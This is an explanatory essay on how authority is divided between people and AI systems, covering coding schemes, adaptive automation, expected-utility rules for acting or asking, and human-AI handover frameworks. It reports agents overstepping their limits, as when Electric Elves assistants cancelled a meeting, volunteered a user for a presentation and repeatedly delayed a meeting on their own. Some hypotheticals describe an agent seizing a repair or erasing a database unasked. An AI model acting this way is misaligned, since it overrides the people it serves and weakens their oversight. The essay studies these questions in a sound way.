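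According to *Alignment-Process-Outcome* (2026), humans usually set the boundaries in human-AI collaboration. They can explicitly authorise an AI to make local decisions, as when a user gives a coding agent full permission, and can take control back when the stakes rise. The dispute over the Amazon outage was partly about such an authorisation. The insiders and the company could have agreed that the distribution was mixed without settling who had given the agent its authority or whether that person was entitled to give it.

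Researchers can also code the assigner separately. *Architecting Human-AI Cocreation for Technical Services* (2025) compares four cases of technical service work. It records the main owner of each activity and what triggers the activity's allocation: a set step in the workflow, an escalation by an AI that is uncertain, or a human supervisor's own choice. Four cases cannot show how common each trigger is, but the difference matters in practice. The shop's developer depends on the agent to recognise its own limits if she receives difficult repairs only when it reports that it is unsure, whereas she needs time to look at the repairs herself if she can take over any she likes.

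The case for leaving out "when" is stronger. Holter and El-Assady tried the question in an early version and found that the answers varied too much and depended heavily on the task. A car trip has city and highway stretches, while a topic analysis might involve exploring early on and tidying up later, and no obvious set of answers fits both. *Neurosymbolic Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) treats autonomy as a continuum along which a system may move as conditions change. This allows for change over time but does not supply a common set of phases either.

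Holter and El-Assady's other argument, that allocation already contains much of the "when", fails on their own example. A second car that the AI drives in the city and the person drives on the highway would get the same two answers as the first, mixed and pre-determined, though the difference could matter a great deal to a pedestrian. Holter and El-Assady accept a version of this criticism and propose a time axis as future work. Their answers generalise over all of a system's interactions, so they do not distinguish a system that learns only at the beginning from one that keeps improving.

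Their model allows a partial remedy, since they say it can describe individual interactions as well as a whole system. A coder could enter the first car twice, as human in the city and AI on the highway, and the second car the other way round. This works for any system whose phases are known in advance. In a negotiated system, the coder could only record who took charge after each occasion, and the next trip might go differently.

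## What do locus, dynamics and granularity add?

Zhang and colleagues adopt Holter and El-Assady's two agency dimensions, redefine them as locus and dynamics, and add granularity, the level of detail at which a party exercises authority. They developed the scheme for a review of human-AI co-creation.

### From 2,799 records to 106 systems

The reviewers searched the ACM Digital Library, a database of computing research, for publications up to August 2024 that contained the word "agency" and at least one of the terms "co-creation", "co-writing", "co-drawing" and "co-design". They found 2,799 records and kept the 728 that came from leading human-computer interaction conferences in the past 20 years. Two researchers then read the titles and abstracts and removed 146 papers on other subjects and 46 that were not full papers, which left 536. After reading these in full, they removed 185 that did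 not involve co-creation, 95 that discussed ideas without a concrete design, and 122 in which people worked only with people or AI only with AI.

Of the final 134 papers, 108 came from a single conference, CHI. Zhang and colleagues classified the AI's behaviour in only 106 of the papers, because the other 28 did not describe a system in enough detail.

The review leaves out purely analytical work and autonomous navigation, so it would probably exclude all three systems that Holter and El-Assady coded, along with their car example. It also leaves out papers that only propose frameworks, so the search was unlikely to find rival schemes.

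Zhang and colleagues' collection includes some papers that seem out of place. They list a paper by Bircanin and colleagues (2021) under all three of their dimensions, although its title describes co-design with adults who have severe intellectual disabilities and doesn't mention AI. "Co-design" often means designing something together with its future users, with or without AI. The collection also includes a paper on PeerConnect, a mentoring system for students, that appeared among CHI's extended abstracts, although the rule was to include only full papers. Such cases cast doubt on any count based on the collection, but they affect the definitions less.

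### The three dimensions

Locus is where primary decision-making authority lies, on a spectrum from human to AI. Under human-centric control, people keep the ultimate authority and the AI assists or advises. The cited example is a study by Lee, Law and Hoffman (2024) of when and how to use AI in design. Under AI-centric control, the AI pursues defined objectives autonomously. The example given is Tholander and Jonsson's (2023) study of designers developing ideas with generative models. Shared forms lie between the two, such as PeerConnect and a system by Louie and colleagues (2020) where novices compose music with an AI and steer it with sliders.

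The AI-centric example is surprising because elsewhere in the review, Zhang and colleagues say the users in that study refined their prompts in response to the AI's output, which seems to put people in charge. Their account of image generators may explain the choice. They call the locus AI-centric when the AI responds to the first prompt, and shared once the user starts refining the picture. On this account, locus follows whoever is producing the work at that moment. But a designer who types a prompt, looks at the picture and deletes it has had the power to decide throughout. Coders who follow the definition would therefore disagree with those who follow the examples about many image generators.

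Dynamics is how a system manages authority over time, and it has two values. In static allocation, designers assign authority in advance through fixed rules, roles or stages, which makes the system predictable. The reviewers give three examples: people and an image generator have distinct roles (Lin et al., 2024), the interface of an AI search system sets the level of control (Sharma, Liao and Xiao, 2024), and music therapy has separate phases (Sun et al., 2024). In dynamic allocation, the situation during the work determines who is in control. Their example is an AI that translates program code, where the quality of the translations influences how the work proceeds (Weisz et al., 2022).

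Granularity also has two values. A party can decide at a high level, about goals or the overall workflow, or at a fine-grained level, about specific actions or parameters. The reviewers cite Gu and colleagues (2024), who studied how data analysts respond to AI assistance, for the high level, and Zhou and colleagues (2024), who studied creative design, for the fine-grained level. The writing assistant of Dhillon and colleagues (2024) illustrates the difference more clearly because it suggests either a sentence or a whole paragraph. A writer who receives a paragraph can accept or reject all its sentences at once, but the AI has already chosen how they fit together.

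Another example fits granularity less well. The reviewers cite Kamath and colleagues (2024) for the difference between parameters from the user's own field, in this case sound design, and parameters from the technology. This is a difference in vocabulary, and a slider for how metallic a sound is can be as fine-grained as one for the model's randomness.

Zhang and colleagues never report how many systems have a human, shared or AI locus, how many are static or dynamic, or how many work at a high or a fine-grained level. An appendix lists papers under each dimension but not under each value. It lists the code-translation study under locus but not under dynamics, although this study is the main example of dynamic allocation. If the coders had given every system a position on every dimension, each system would appear in all three lists. They probably recorded which papers were relevant to each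 dimension. That helps readers find examples but can't show whether, for instance, human-centric systems are usually static.

### A separate count of what the AI does

Zhang and colleagues report numbers only for the AI's initiative. They sort the 106 systems into five patterns of behaviour, using terms from the sociologist Werner Rammert.

| Pattern | Systems | When the AI acts |
|---|---|---|
| Passive | 18 | Only when the user directly invokes it |
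| Reactive | 34 | In response to the user's input or actions |
| Semi-active | 12 | On its own, under specific conditions |
| Proactive | 9 | On its own initiative |
| Co-operative | 33 | Alongside the user, as a collaborator |

In 52 of the 106 systems, the AI only responds to the user, and in just nine it is proactive. The search ended in August 2024, so these counts are a poor guide to how today's agents behave.

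Initiative is also different from authority, so reading the table as a ranking of who decides would give wrong answers in cases like these. A proactive writing assistant can offer a new paragraph every minute to a novelist who deletes them all. A passive script does nothing until a developer starts it, but may then erase a database without asking for confirmation.

The figures are rough even as a count of initiative. Farsight, a tool that warns developers about possible harms from an AI application, is used as an example of both co-operative and proactive behaviour, yet the five figures add up to 106, so it can have been counted only once. Zhang and colleagues first define semi-active AI as starting actions under specific conditions, but later describe it as giving support when users request it, which is close to their first definition of passive AI. The appendix uses different labels, with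 "automatic" in place of "co-operative". It lists only eight papers as passive and puts the code-translation study under four of the five patterns.

### What changes from the two-part scheme

| Holter and El-Assady | Zhang and colleagues | What is different |
|---|---|---|
| Distribution: human, mixed or AI | Locus: human-centric, shared or AI-centric, on a spectrum | The question is who has primary authority, instead of whether both parties can ever take control |
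| Allocation: pre-determined or negotiated | Dynamics: static or dynamic | "Dynamic" includes changes that nobody negotiates |
| No equivalent | Granularity: high-level or fine-grained | New |

Locus handles advisory systems better than distribution does. In ProtoSteer, for example, an AI generates material for an expert to edit. Such a tool had no obvious place in the two-part scheme, where "human" meant fully manual work. Under locus it is human-centric, which allows for AI assistance.

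Granularity is most useful when combined with locus. Suppose the online shop's developer decides that discount codes should expire at midnight, and her agent decides how to write the function that checks the time. Under the two-part scheme, a coder would label this arrangement mixed. With granularity, the coder can record that the developer has authority over the goal and the agent over the details. This requires two answers for locus, one at each level of detail. The reviewers don't mention this and seem to intend a single answer for each system.

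Granularity does not measure how much a decision matters. An agent that may only release software and one that may only name variables could both count as having fine-grained authority, because each is limited to a specific action, even though only a bad release can shut down the business. Distinguishing the two cases requires also asking about consequences.

The word "primary" is also ambiguous, because it could refer to the number of decisions or their importance. If the developer makes one decision about the goal and the agent makes fifty about the code, a rater who counts decisions will assign primary authority to the agent, while one who weighs them by importance will probably assign it to the developer. "Mixed" was vague, but a rater could check it by asking whether each party can take control at some point.

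The most important loss is "negotiated", which required the human and the AI to agree on their roles. A dynamic system only has to determine control during the work, with or without such agreement. The allocation is dynamic if the agent takes over a repair because it has calculated that the developer is too slow, and also if it offers to take over and she accepts. The developer has a say only in the second case, and a team choosing between two agents would want to know about that difference.

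Zhang and colleagues still use the word "negotiated" in passing. They write that people and AI may share control of text through dynamic allocation "negotiated via interaction", and they mention a "dynamically negotiated locus of control" in complex projects that combine several media. But "negotiated" is no longer one of the answers a coder can choose.

### Two questions inside "dynamics"

A coder who applies the labels "static" and "dynamic" has to judge both whether authority changes hands during the work and whether the designers fixed the rule for this beforehand. The two answers can vary independently, which gives four combinations.

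| | The designers fixed the rule beforehand | The parties settle it during the work |
|---|---|---|
| **Authority stays with one party** | The agent may always edit files, and only the developer may ever release them | The developer and the agent agree at the start who will choose the repair, and keep to it |
| **Authority changes hands** | A person drives in the city and the AI drives on the highway | The driver and the car work out in heavy rain who should take over |

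The city-and-highway car belongs at the bottom left, where the two labels are confusing. By the reviewers' definition, the car is static because its designers set the rule. They treat music therapy with separate phases as static for the same reason. Yet control of the car depends on the situation and can pass back and forth several times in an afternoon, which most people would call dynamic. Holter and El-Assady's term "pre-determined" avoids the confusion because it describes only the rule.

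The top right is easy to overlook because authority does not shift after the start. Suppose the developer and the agent agree on Monday that she will choose the repair, and she does so on Tuesday. An observer on Tuesday could not tell this system from one where only she could ever have chosen. The difference appears with the next fault, when the agent might get the choice.

Keeping the two questions apart is useful in practice. A person needs to be ready to take over only if authority can change hands, regardless of who wrote the rule. If the designers fixed the rule, someone investigating a bad release can work out who was in charge from the design and the circumstances. If the parties settled it that night, the investigator also needs a record of what they agreed.

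When a coder classifies a system, "changes hands" has to mean that authority can change hands. Otherwise the same car would move up a row whenever its owner made a trip within the city. For a single trip, the coder should record whether authority actually changed hands.

The code-translation study is harder to classify, although the reviewers use it as an example of dynamic allocation. Zhang and colleagues write elsewhere that the AI translates when the programmer asks, and the programmer finds and corrects its errors. The programmer will presumably keep more of the translations when they are good, so the AI's share of the finished code can change while authority stays with the programmer.

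The right-hand column still covers more than negotiation. It also includes a driver who can take over whenever she likes by pressing a button, without consulting the car. Control is settled during the journey in this case too, because nobody could tell who is driving from the design and the road alone. Recording how this differs from negotiation requires specifying who may change control.

### An older trio from human-factors research

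Human factors researchers, who study how people work with machines, had identified three similar features years earlier. The U.S. Air Force's *Autonomous Horizons* (2015), a plan for teaming airmen with autonomous systems, discusses the level of autonomy, the choice of when to use it, and the granularity of control. It does not yet present these as a set of three, and it lists granularity with robustness (the range of conditions a machine can handle) and span of control (the range of functions it covers).

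The National Academies come closer to naming three dimensions, since they call granularity "a third major factor" after level and timing, but their introduction also names a fourth, how authority is distributed between the human and the AI. The two documents are not independent, because Endsley, who chaired the National Academies' committee, was the Air Force's chief scientist in 2015 and signed the foreword to the Air Force's plan.

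Level of automation roughly corresponds to locus, but it also measures how much of the work the machine does. The U.S. Air Force names six common levels. At the lowest, the human does everything. At the next three, the machine carries out the human's decisions, combines data for the human, or lists and ranks options. All four levels are human-centric because the machine at most assists or advises, so locus alone does not distinguish a pilot with a sophisticated adviser from a pilot with none.

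The next level, supervisory control, fits two values of locus. The machine takes in information, makes decisions and acts, while the human sets goals and can intervene. Because the human can intervene, she seems to retain ultimate authority, which is how Zhang and colleagues define human-centric control. But the machine also pursues defined objectives autonomously, which is how they define AI-centric control. Many coding agents work roughly like this, so the ambiguity is likely to come up often.

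Timing and dynamics overlap less than their names suggest. The ground-collision avoidance system in fighter aircraft hands control back to the pilot after flying the recovery. The National Academies present it as a case of adaptive automation, in which the system itself changes the level of automation during the work. Zhang and colleagues would have to classify it as static because it follows a fixed rule. The U.S. Air Force also cites it as an example of full autonomy, the highest of its six levels, although the pilot flies the aircraft the rest of the time. The level alone doesn't show that the system has control only during the recovery, which is a good reason to record timing separately.

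The two versions of granularity have much in common. The U.S. Air Force version concerns how detailed the human's instructions have to be, and distinguishes manual control, programming each task, choosing from a playbook of preset behaviours, and giving only a goal. Zhang and colleagues' version concerns the level of detail at which a party exercises authority, including details that a person may adjust but doesn't have to. For example, an image generator that works from a short prompt but also offers thirty optional sliders needs very little instruction but allows a great deal of control.

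The two literatures also use opposite labels. The National Academies call giving a machine only a goal "low" granularity, while Zhang and colleagues call it "high-level" control. Anyone combining their results has to translate the terms first.

The 2025 review cites none of this earlier work. Its 210 references include nothing by Endsley, the Air Force or the National Academies, and it presents its scheme as an extension of Holter and El-Assady. The review seems to have arrived at a similar trio independently, from music and drawing programs instead of aircraft. This is some evidence that designers in very different fields face the same three questions, but similar names don't justify applying one field's findings to another. The U.S. Air Force expects workload to fall when a machine needs less detailed instructions, but the designer of a music program can't infer from this whether to remove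 a slider that composers can already ignore.

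## Who can transfer authority, and by what rule?

The power to decide a matter is separate from the power to decide who decides it. Suppose the online shop's agent may release software on weekdays, but the developer may suspend that permission whenever she likes. Her power to move authority from one party to another can be called the transfer power. If she left it unused for a year, a count of decisions would show the agent in charge of every release, even though she could have ended the arrangement at any time.

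Holter and El-Assady's label "negotiated" does not specify who holds this power, so a coder has to record it separately.

### Four possible holders

| Holder | How authority moves | Example | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| The designer | By a rule fixed before the work starts | A person drives in the city and the AI on the highway | Nobody can depart from the rule when it fits badly |
| The human | She changes the level of automation during the work | The developer lets the agent release software tonight | She may be too busy to make the change |
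| The AI | The system changes the level during the work | The agent takes over a repair because the developer seems overloaded | She may not see the change coming |
| Both | One party proposes a change and the other agrees | The agent offers to take over and the developer accepts | Agreement takes time and may not come |

Researchers call the second arrangement, in which the operator adapts the system, adaptable automation. They call the third, in which the system adapts itself, adaptive automation.

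It can also be hard to tell whether the designer or the AI holds the power to transfer authority, because every adaptive system follows a rule that somebody wrote. For example, one system takes over a fighter aircraft to stop it from hitting the ground. The National Academies call this system adaptive because the software makes the change, but its designers set the condition for a takeover long before the flight. If the power to transfer authority means the power to choose when authority moves, the designers have it.

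A fixed rule suits this case unusually well because the pilot has no time to discuss who should fly, instruments can measure the danger, and everyone agrees that the aircraft should avoid the ground. The National Academies report that the system has been credited with saving several lives, though it may also make pilots complacent. A fixed rule such as "withdraw any release after which orders fall by a fifth" would suit the online shop less well, because orders also fall when a sale ends, and the developer might accept fewer orders for an hour to keep an urgent security repair in place.

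The power to transfer authority can be shared in the same ways as any other power. Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo (2007), in *Adaptive Automation for Human-Robot Teaming in Future Command and Control Systems*, consider soldiers who supervise several uncrewed vehicles. They recommend that early adaptive systems leave decision authority with the operator, and suggest that the software either ask permission to switch on some automation or announce that it will do so unless the operator objects. For safety and crew protection, they would let the software respond without permission.

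These three options match levels 5, 6 and 7 of the 1978 scale, applied to the transfer of authority instead of the task. The second option is weaker than the recommendation implies, because an operator too overloaded to read the announcement counts as having consented to the transfer, and overload is the usual reason for switching the automation on.

### What should trigger a transfer?

Software that moves authority by itself needs a signal. Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo describe five sources:

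- critical events, such as the start of a weapon delivery
- the operator's measured performance
- her physiological state
- a model that predicts when operators will struggle
- some combination of these

An event trigger works only for events somebody anticipated, and it does not account for how the operator is coping. A predictive model does not distinguish between operators. Performance measures reflect the individual operator but can take from tens of seconds to many minutes, which may be too slow in combat. Physiological measures are faster, although in 2007 nobody had shown that they worked reliably in rough field conditions.

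A signal may also not determine whether control should pass to the person or to the system. *Adaptive automation* (2018), a study of visually distracted driving, describes two reasonable policies. If the person supervising an automated task is inattentive, the system can hand control back to re-engage her. If a person working manually is overloaded, the system can take control from her. A driver looking at her phone fits the first policy if the car is driving, and roughly fits the second if she is driving. Handing her the wheel while she is distracted might restore her attention or cause a crash.

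Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo report an experiment in which a person's performance could trigger a transfer of authority to software. Participants supervised a drone and a ground vehicle in a simulation, answered messages, and watched a map for changes. One condition had no automation. In another, software took over identifying the drone's targets regardless of how participants performed. In the adaptive condition, it took over only if a participant had been noticing fewer than half of the changes on the map. After the switching point, participants noticed more changes with either kind of automation than with none, and the most with the adaptive kind. They also reported a lower workload with either kind than with none.

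Hilburn and colleagues found something similar with military air traffic controllers, according to the same paper. A tool that planned aircraft descents reduced the controllers' workload more when it came on only in heavy traffic than when it was always on. Johnson (2025), in *Teaming With Technology*, pooled studies from 2000 to 2025 and found that adaptive automation reliably lowers workload and moderately improves performance.

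This is decent evidence that authority should be transferable, but much weaker evidence about who should transfer it. Both experiments compared software that switches authority by itself with fixed arrangements, so neither shows how the operators would have done if they had controlled the switching themselves.

### When to act, ask or do nothing

Whoever can transfer authority needs a rule for when to do so. *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Horvitz, 1999) derives one from expected utility, the average value of an action's possible outcomes weighted by their probabilities. Horvitz's program, LookOut, estimated the probability that a user who opened an email in Microsoft Outlook wanted to schedule something. It then used expected utility to choose whether to fill in an appointment, ask the user if she wanted one, or do nothing. This choice partly determined who had authority,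 because asking gave the decision to the user.

Let p be the probability that the user wants the action. The derivation starts with two options and four outcomes, since the software can act or not, and the user can want the action or not. The expected utility of acting is

EU(act) = p × (value of a wanted action) + (1 − p) × (value of an unwanted action)

and the expected utility of doing nothing has the same form, with the two values of inaction. Setting the two equal gives the threshold p* above which the software should act. If both kinds of inaction are worth zero, the result is

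p* = harm of an unwanted action / (harm of an unwanted action + benefit of a wanted one)

Horvitz uses symbols, so the numbers in this example are invented. Suppose the shop's agent suspects that the latest release is faulty and is considering withdrawing it. Withdrawing it is worth 10 if the developer would want that and −30 if not, and doing nothing is worth 0. If p is the probability that the developer would want the withdrawal, the expected value of withdrawing is 10p − 30(1 − p), or 40p − 30. The agent should therefore act only if p is above 0.75. If an unwanted withdrawal did only as much harm as a wanted one did good, the threshold would be 0.5.

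The agent could also ask first. Asking is worth 8 if the developer wants the withdrawal, rather than 10, because of the delay, and −2 if she doesn't, because of the interruption. Its expected utility is 8p − 2(1 − p), or 10p − 2, which exceeds zero when p is above 0.20. Acting has a higher expected utility than asking when 40p − 30 exceeds 10p − 2, which happens when p is above 28/30, or about 0.93.

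| Probability that she wants the withdrawal | Best option | Who decides about the withdrawal |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.20 | Do nothing | The agent, by leaving the release up |
| 0.20 to about 0.93 | Ask | The developer |
| Above about 0.93 | Withdraw the release | The agent |

When asking is an option, the probability needed to justify acting alone rises from 0.75 to 0.93. At a probability of 0.85, acting is worth 4, which is better than doing nothing, but asking is worth 6.5.

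The thresholds depend on the situation. Horvitz notes that an unwanted action does more harm when the user is concentrating on something else, which raises the threshold for acting. Failing to act does more harm when she is in a hurry, which lowers it. The disruption caused by asking matters just as much. Suppose a question at three in the morning is worth 6 less, whether or not the developer wants the withdrawal, because it wakes her. Asking is then worth 10p − 8, which beats doing nothing only when p is above 0.80 and beats acting only when p is below about 0.73, so it is never the best option. The agent does nothing up to 0.75 and acts above that. The developer no longer decides any of the doubtful cases because she is asleep, although nobody has changed the agent's permissions.

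The rule also depends on an accurate probability estimate. If the agent estimates 0.95 when the true figure is 0.80, it will withdraw the release for an expected gain of 2, when asking would have been worth 6. Someone also has to supply the utilities. LookOut came with default values, but users could enter their own or set the two thresholds directly. A user who does this holds much of the power to transfer authority, even though the software applies the rule to each message without consulting her. An organisation that wants people to control when an agent acts alone could therefore let them set the agent's thresholds, which takes far less of their time than approving each transfer.

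### Asking, waiting and taking control back

Horvitz's rule covers the moment when the software chooses, but not how long it should wait for an answer if it asks, or what it should do if none comes. LookOut could give up without much harm, since its user could always open the calendar herself. In *Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World*, Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe (2002) studied a system in which other people were waiting too.

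The Electric Elves were software assistants that a research group at the University of Southern California used for more than six months. Each user had an assistant called Friday, which notified colleagues whether the user would make a meeting and could delay or cancel it for her. Friday could estimate from the user's location whether she would attend, but the user usually knew this better than Friday did.

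An early version of Friday learned from its user's past choices when to decide alone and when to ask. After asking, it waited indefinitely, leaving colleagues in the meeting room without an answer. The designers then added a five-minute limit, after which Friday made the decision itself. One Friday agent reached the limit and wrongly cancelled the group's weekly research meeting. Another volunteered Tambe for a presentation he didn't want to give, and a third delayed a single meeting almost 50 times, by five minutes each time.

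Scerri and colleagues concluded that the agent should plan a sequence of transfers in advance, which they call a transfer-of-control strategy. In their notation, H(5)A means the human has control for up to five minutes, and if she doesn't decide, the agent does. A strategy can also include steps that allow more time for the decision, such as postponing a meeting.

To compare strategies, they calculate the expected utility of each. For a strategy that asks the human, waits until time T and then lets the agent decide, it is

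EU = ∫₀ᵀ f(t) × [h(t) − c(t)] dt + S(T) × [a(T) − c(T)]

Here f(t) is the probability density of a reply at time t, h(t) is the expected quality of the human's decision, c(t) is the loss from waiting until then, S(T) is the probability that no reply has come by the deadline, and a(T) is the expected quality of the agent's decision. The integral adds up the cases in which the human replies in time. The last term covers the remaining cases, in which the team gets the agent's decision and bears the full loss from waiting.

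For example, suppose the human's decision is worth 10 and the agent's is worth 6, and each minute of waiting subtracts 0.4. The human takes five minutes to reply on average, and her chance of replying in the next minute stays the same however long the agent has already waited. She then has a 63% chance of replying within five minutes.

| Strategy | Expected utility |
|---|---|
| The agent decides at once | 6.0 |
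| Ask, wait five minutes, then the agent decides | 7.3 |
| Ask and wait for as long as it takes | 8.0 |

The deadline makes things worse here. After five minutes of silence, the human is still five minutes away from replying on average, so further waiting loses 2 through delay but improves the decision by 4. The same is true after ten minutes or an hour. Scerri and colleagues prove more generally that an agent that was right to ask should never take control back if the loss from delay doesn't accelerate and the chance of a reply stays constant.

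A deadline is useful when one of these conditions fails. In the Electric Elves, each further minute of delay did more harm because more people were sitting in the meeting room. For the shop's agent at night, the chance of a reply falls, since ten minutes of silence suggest that the developer is asleep. A team that sets a deadline should know which of these reasons applies, because a deadline chosen for a crowded meeting room may be far too short for a sleeping developer whose shop is losing very little.

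Deadlines also give people very different amounts of authority depending on where they are. Users of the Electric Elves took about five minutes to answer at their desks but about an hour on a handheld device. H(5)A gives the user the first chance to decide in both places, but under the same assumption of a constant chance of reply, she makes the decision 63% of the time at her desk and 8% of the time elsewhere.

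Postponing a decision can be better than either waiting for the user or taking over. Scerri and colleagues show that a postponement is most valuable when the chance of a reply is moderate. If the chance is very low, the user won't answer even with more time, and if it is very high, the user would have answered soon anyway. Each further delay annoys colleagues more than the last, so one long postponement can be better than fifty short ones, which the agent can find out only by planning ahead.

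The final system chose its strategy again as circumstances changed. Scerri and colleagues report that it made many thousands of these choices and that they were consistently sensible. That is mostly the designers' own assessment, and at least two of them were also users, so their experience of deployment may be more informative. Some users wanted to be sure of getting certain decisions, so the designers let them forbid the agent to take particular actions or require it to take them. This gave users back some of the power to transfer authority, which the agent had been using on their behalf.

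### Learning to defer

The Electric Elves relied on rough estimates of how good each party's decisions were. In learning to defer, a branch of machine learning, the software estimates this for each case from data. A model receives a case and either answers it or passes it to a person. For a case x, it should defer if

(human's expected loss on x) + (cost of asking) < (model's expected loss on x)

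The loss measures how bad a mistake is. If all mistakes are equally bad and asking adds nothing to the loss, the rule sends each case to whichever party is less likely to be wrong.

Suppose a model checks changes to the shop's code, and a reviewer is available.

| Change | Model's chance of error | Reviewer's chance of error | Who should judge it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A new label on a button | 2% | 5% | The model |
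| A new discount rule | 30% | 10% | The reviewer |
| A fault that appears once a month | 40% | 50% | The model |

Simpler rules get the third row wrong. Many systems pass a case on whenever the model is unsure, and Scerri and colleagues mention earlier work that used uncertainty alone to decide when to transfer authority. But the reviewer may find the same cases hard. In this row, she would do worse than the model and take an afternoon to do it. If asking her is as bad as a 25% chance of error, the model should also decide the discount rule itself, since her 10% chance of error plus 25% is more than the model's 30%.

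To learn the rule, the model needs records of the person's past decisions and the correct answers, so the rule fits a particular reviewer in particular conditions. If a beginner replaces the veteran reviewer, the model will keep deferring on discount rules as it did before. A reviewer who is sent only the difficult cases may also get tired or lose her sense of what an ordinary change looks like, and the records would then no longer reflect her chance of error.

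The human judges the deferred cases, but the software controls which cases are transferred. She can't call in a case that the model has kept, and she won't know it existed unless the system reports it. A 2026 proposal for moving authority between people and AI also compares human and machine accuracy, but as one of four triggers.

### Four states and four triggers

*Human–AI Handovers*, a preprint posted in March 2026, presents a framework called Dynamic Authority Reversal, in which the work is always in one of four states.

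| State | Who decides |
|---|---|
| Human leads | The human approves, changes or rejects what the AI recommends |
| AI leads | The AI proposes an action and carries it out unless the human overrides it in time |
| Co-leadership | Neither can act alone, and an agreed procedure combines their judgements |
| Mutual override | Either party has halted the work until somebody resolves the problem |

Four kinds of trigger move the work between states. The data superiority trigger gives the AI more authority when it has outperformed a baseline, such as unaided people, by a set margin for a set period. The other three return authority to the human or stop the work. The contextual judgement trigger applies when a case is unlike the training data or depends on unwritten knowledge. The risk trigger applies when the possible harm exceeds a limit, and the ethics trigger when a law, a professional code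 or a similar constraint is at stake.

The preprint illustrates this with an AI that screens chest X-rays for pneumonia. At first, a radiologist makes every diagnosis. An audit then finds that the AI has been 8% more accurate than the radiologist across 500 routine cases in which its confidence was above 0.95. The AI takes the lead on such cases, and its diagnosis goes on record unless the radiologist overrides it within 60 seconds. Later, the AI is 0.97 confident about a patient whose records show a history of atypical presentations. A detector for unusual cases halts the process, and the radiologist decides.

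Data superiority compares the human and the AI over a whole class of cases, so it is a coarser test than learning to defer but easier to audit. An AI that is better on average over 500 routine X-rays may still be worse on the 40 that show a rare condition, and the other triggers exist partly to catch such cases. The preprint also warns that when a model is uncertain about a hard case, the human won't necessarily do better.

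The preprint derives its states by asking who proposes an action and who can carry it out, but it has no state for work that a human proposes and an AI carries out. Most requests to a coding agent are of this kind. Two of the states also overlap. If the shop's agent proposes a release and waits for the developer's approval, the human leads according to the criteria for that state, but the derivation classifies an AI proposal that needs human approval as co-leadership.

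The framework divides the power to transfer authority. A committee sets the thresholds, and software detects when a reading crosses one. Operators can contest a transfer they think is wrong, but the committee reviews it only afterwards. A timer forces a human check if any state lasts too long, and a log records each state, trigger and threshold. According to the preprint, the choice of thresholds is political, since a lower threshold for data superiority gives more power to the AI and to whoever favours it.

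None of this has been peer-reviewed or tested, so for now it is best read as a design with some useful parts. The preprint lists ten propositions for others to test, including the basic one that moving authority this way produces better decisions than leaving it in place.

### Why the entry and exit thresholds should differ

One of those parts is hysteresis, which means that the threshold for gaining authority is higher than the one for losing it. Suppose an AI leads whenever its accuracy over the last hundred cases is above 0.95, and the human leads otherwise. The AI starts in charge, and four successive readings are 0.96, 0.94, 0.96 and 0.94. Authority passes to the human at the second reading, back to the AI at the third and to the human again at the fourth, although the AI's accuracy has hardly changed. If the AI still needs to exceed 0.95 to take the lead but loses it only below 0.92,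 the same readings cause no handovers.

Each handover takes effort, because the human has to notice that she is in charge and work out what is going on. If the system hands her control three times in an hour for no good reason, she also learns to ignore the announcement. But the gap also means that if the AI's accuracy really has fallen to 0.93 and stays there, the AI keeps authority it could not have gained at that level. The preprint recommends setting the gap based on how much performance has varied in the past, and says that simulations could help find the best width.

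Hysteresis makes sense only for repeated readings of the same quantity. In the X-ray example, the 0.95 threshold applies to the AI's confidence about each patient separately. Keeping the AI in charge at 0.93 because it was confident about the previous patient would be a mistake.

A second threshold also makes it harder to reconstruct who was in charge. With one threshold, an investigator can tell from an accuracy of 0.94 that the human was leading. With two, who was leading depends on which threshold accuracy crossed last, so the investigator also needs the earlier readings.

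### Should the person or the software hold the power?

Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo describe a trade-off between letting the system transfer authority and leaving that to the operator. If the system does it, its behaviour becomes less predictable to the operator, who may also resent a computer telling her when she may work by hand. An operator who transfers authority herself knows what is happening but has one more task.

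*Adaptable (Not Adaptive) Automation* (Calhoun, 2022) reviewed studies that compared adaptable automation, where the operator chooses the level of automation, with adaptive automation, where the system chooses it. According to the National Academies' summary, the studies generally found that adaptable automation was better for workload, task performance and people's preferences, but Calhoun cautioned that there were few of them. The workload result is surprising, since choosing the level is extra work. Perhaps people who choose when the level changes can prepare for it, which would save them more effort than choosing takes.

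The National Academies also cite studies in which operators became too busy to change the level, or in which changing it added to their manual work. So the advantage may disappear in the emergencies for which designers want adaptive systems. Miller and colleagues recommend mixing the two approaches, and the National Academies ask for more research on their benefits and drawbacks.

An experiment on classifying images points the other way. Fügener, Grahl and colleagues (2022), in *Cognitive Challenges in Human–Artificial Intelligence Collaboration*, let people delegate images to an AI in one arrangement and let the AI delegate images to people in another. The AI classified images better than the people did. People and AI together outperformed the AI alone only when the AI delegated, and they did so even when the people it delegated to performed poorly. People who delegated to the AI gained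 little. They weren't averse to using it, but they misjudged which images they could classify themselves.

A hypothetical example shows how much a team's accuracy can depend on who delegates. An AI classifies 80 of 100 images correctly, and a person classifies 70 correctly. Of the 20 images the AI is least sure about, it would get 8 right and the person would get 12 right. If the AI passes those 20 to the person, the pair gets 72 + 12 = 84 right. If the person instead hands over 50 images but can't tell which ones she would get wrong, the pair gets about 35 + 40 = 75 right, which is worse than the AI alone. The AI can delegate well here with little information about people, as long as its confidence roughly predicts its errors.

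These findings conflict less than they seem to. In Fügener's experiment, whoever held the transfer power decided case by case whether to hand over the decision, and only accuracy mattered. In most work on adaptable automation, an operator chooses how much help she wants with a continuing task, and her awareness of the situation and readiness for the change matter. A person who is very good at judging when she is about to be overloaded may still be very bad at predicting which of a hundred pictures she will mislabel.

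The shop could therefore split the power to transfer authority. The agent could decide which proposed changes to handle and which to pass to the developer, provided that somebody regularly checks a sample of the ones it kept. The developer could decide when the agent may work alone and set the thresholds it uses to sort changes. She should do this in advance, during the day, because the agent will need those rules at night.

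## At what level of detail is authority held?

A developer can decide what her software should do and leave every line of code to an agent, or she can dictate the code and let the agent do the typing. The granularity dimension of Zhang and colleagues has only two values for this, "high-level" and "fine-grained", and more levels make it easier to see where authority changes hands. Suppose the online shop's team divides the repair of the discount codes like this:

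| Level | Decision | Who settles it |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | A code works until midnight on its last day | Developer |
| Plan | Patch the date check and leave the rest of the checkout alone | Developer |
| Step | Which functions to edit, which tests to write and run | Agent |
| Parameter | Release to 5% of customers at first | Developer |

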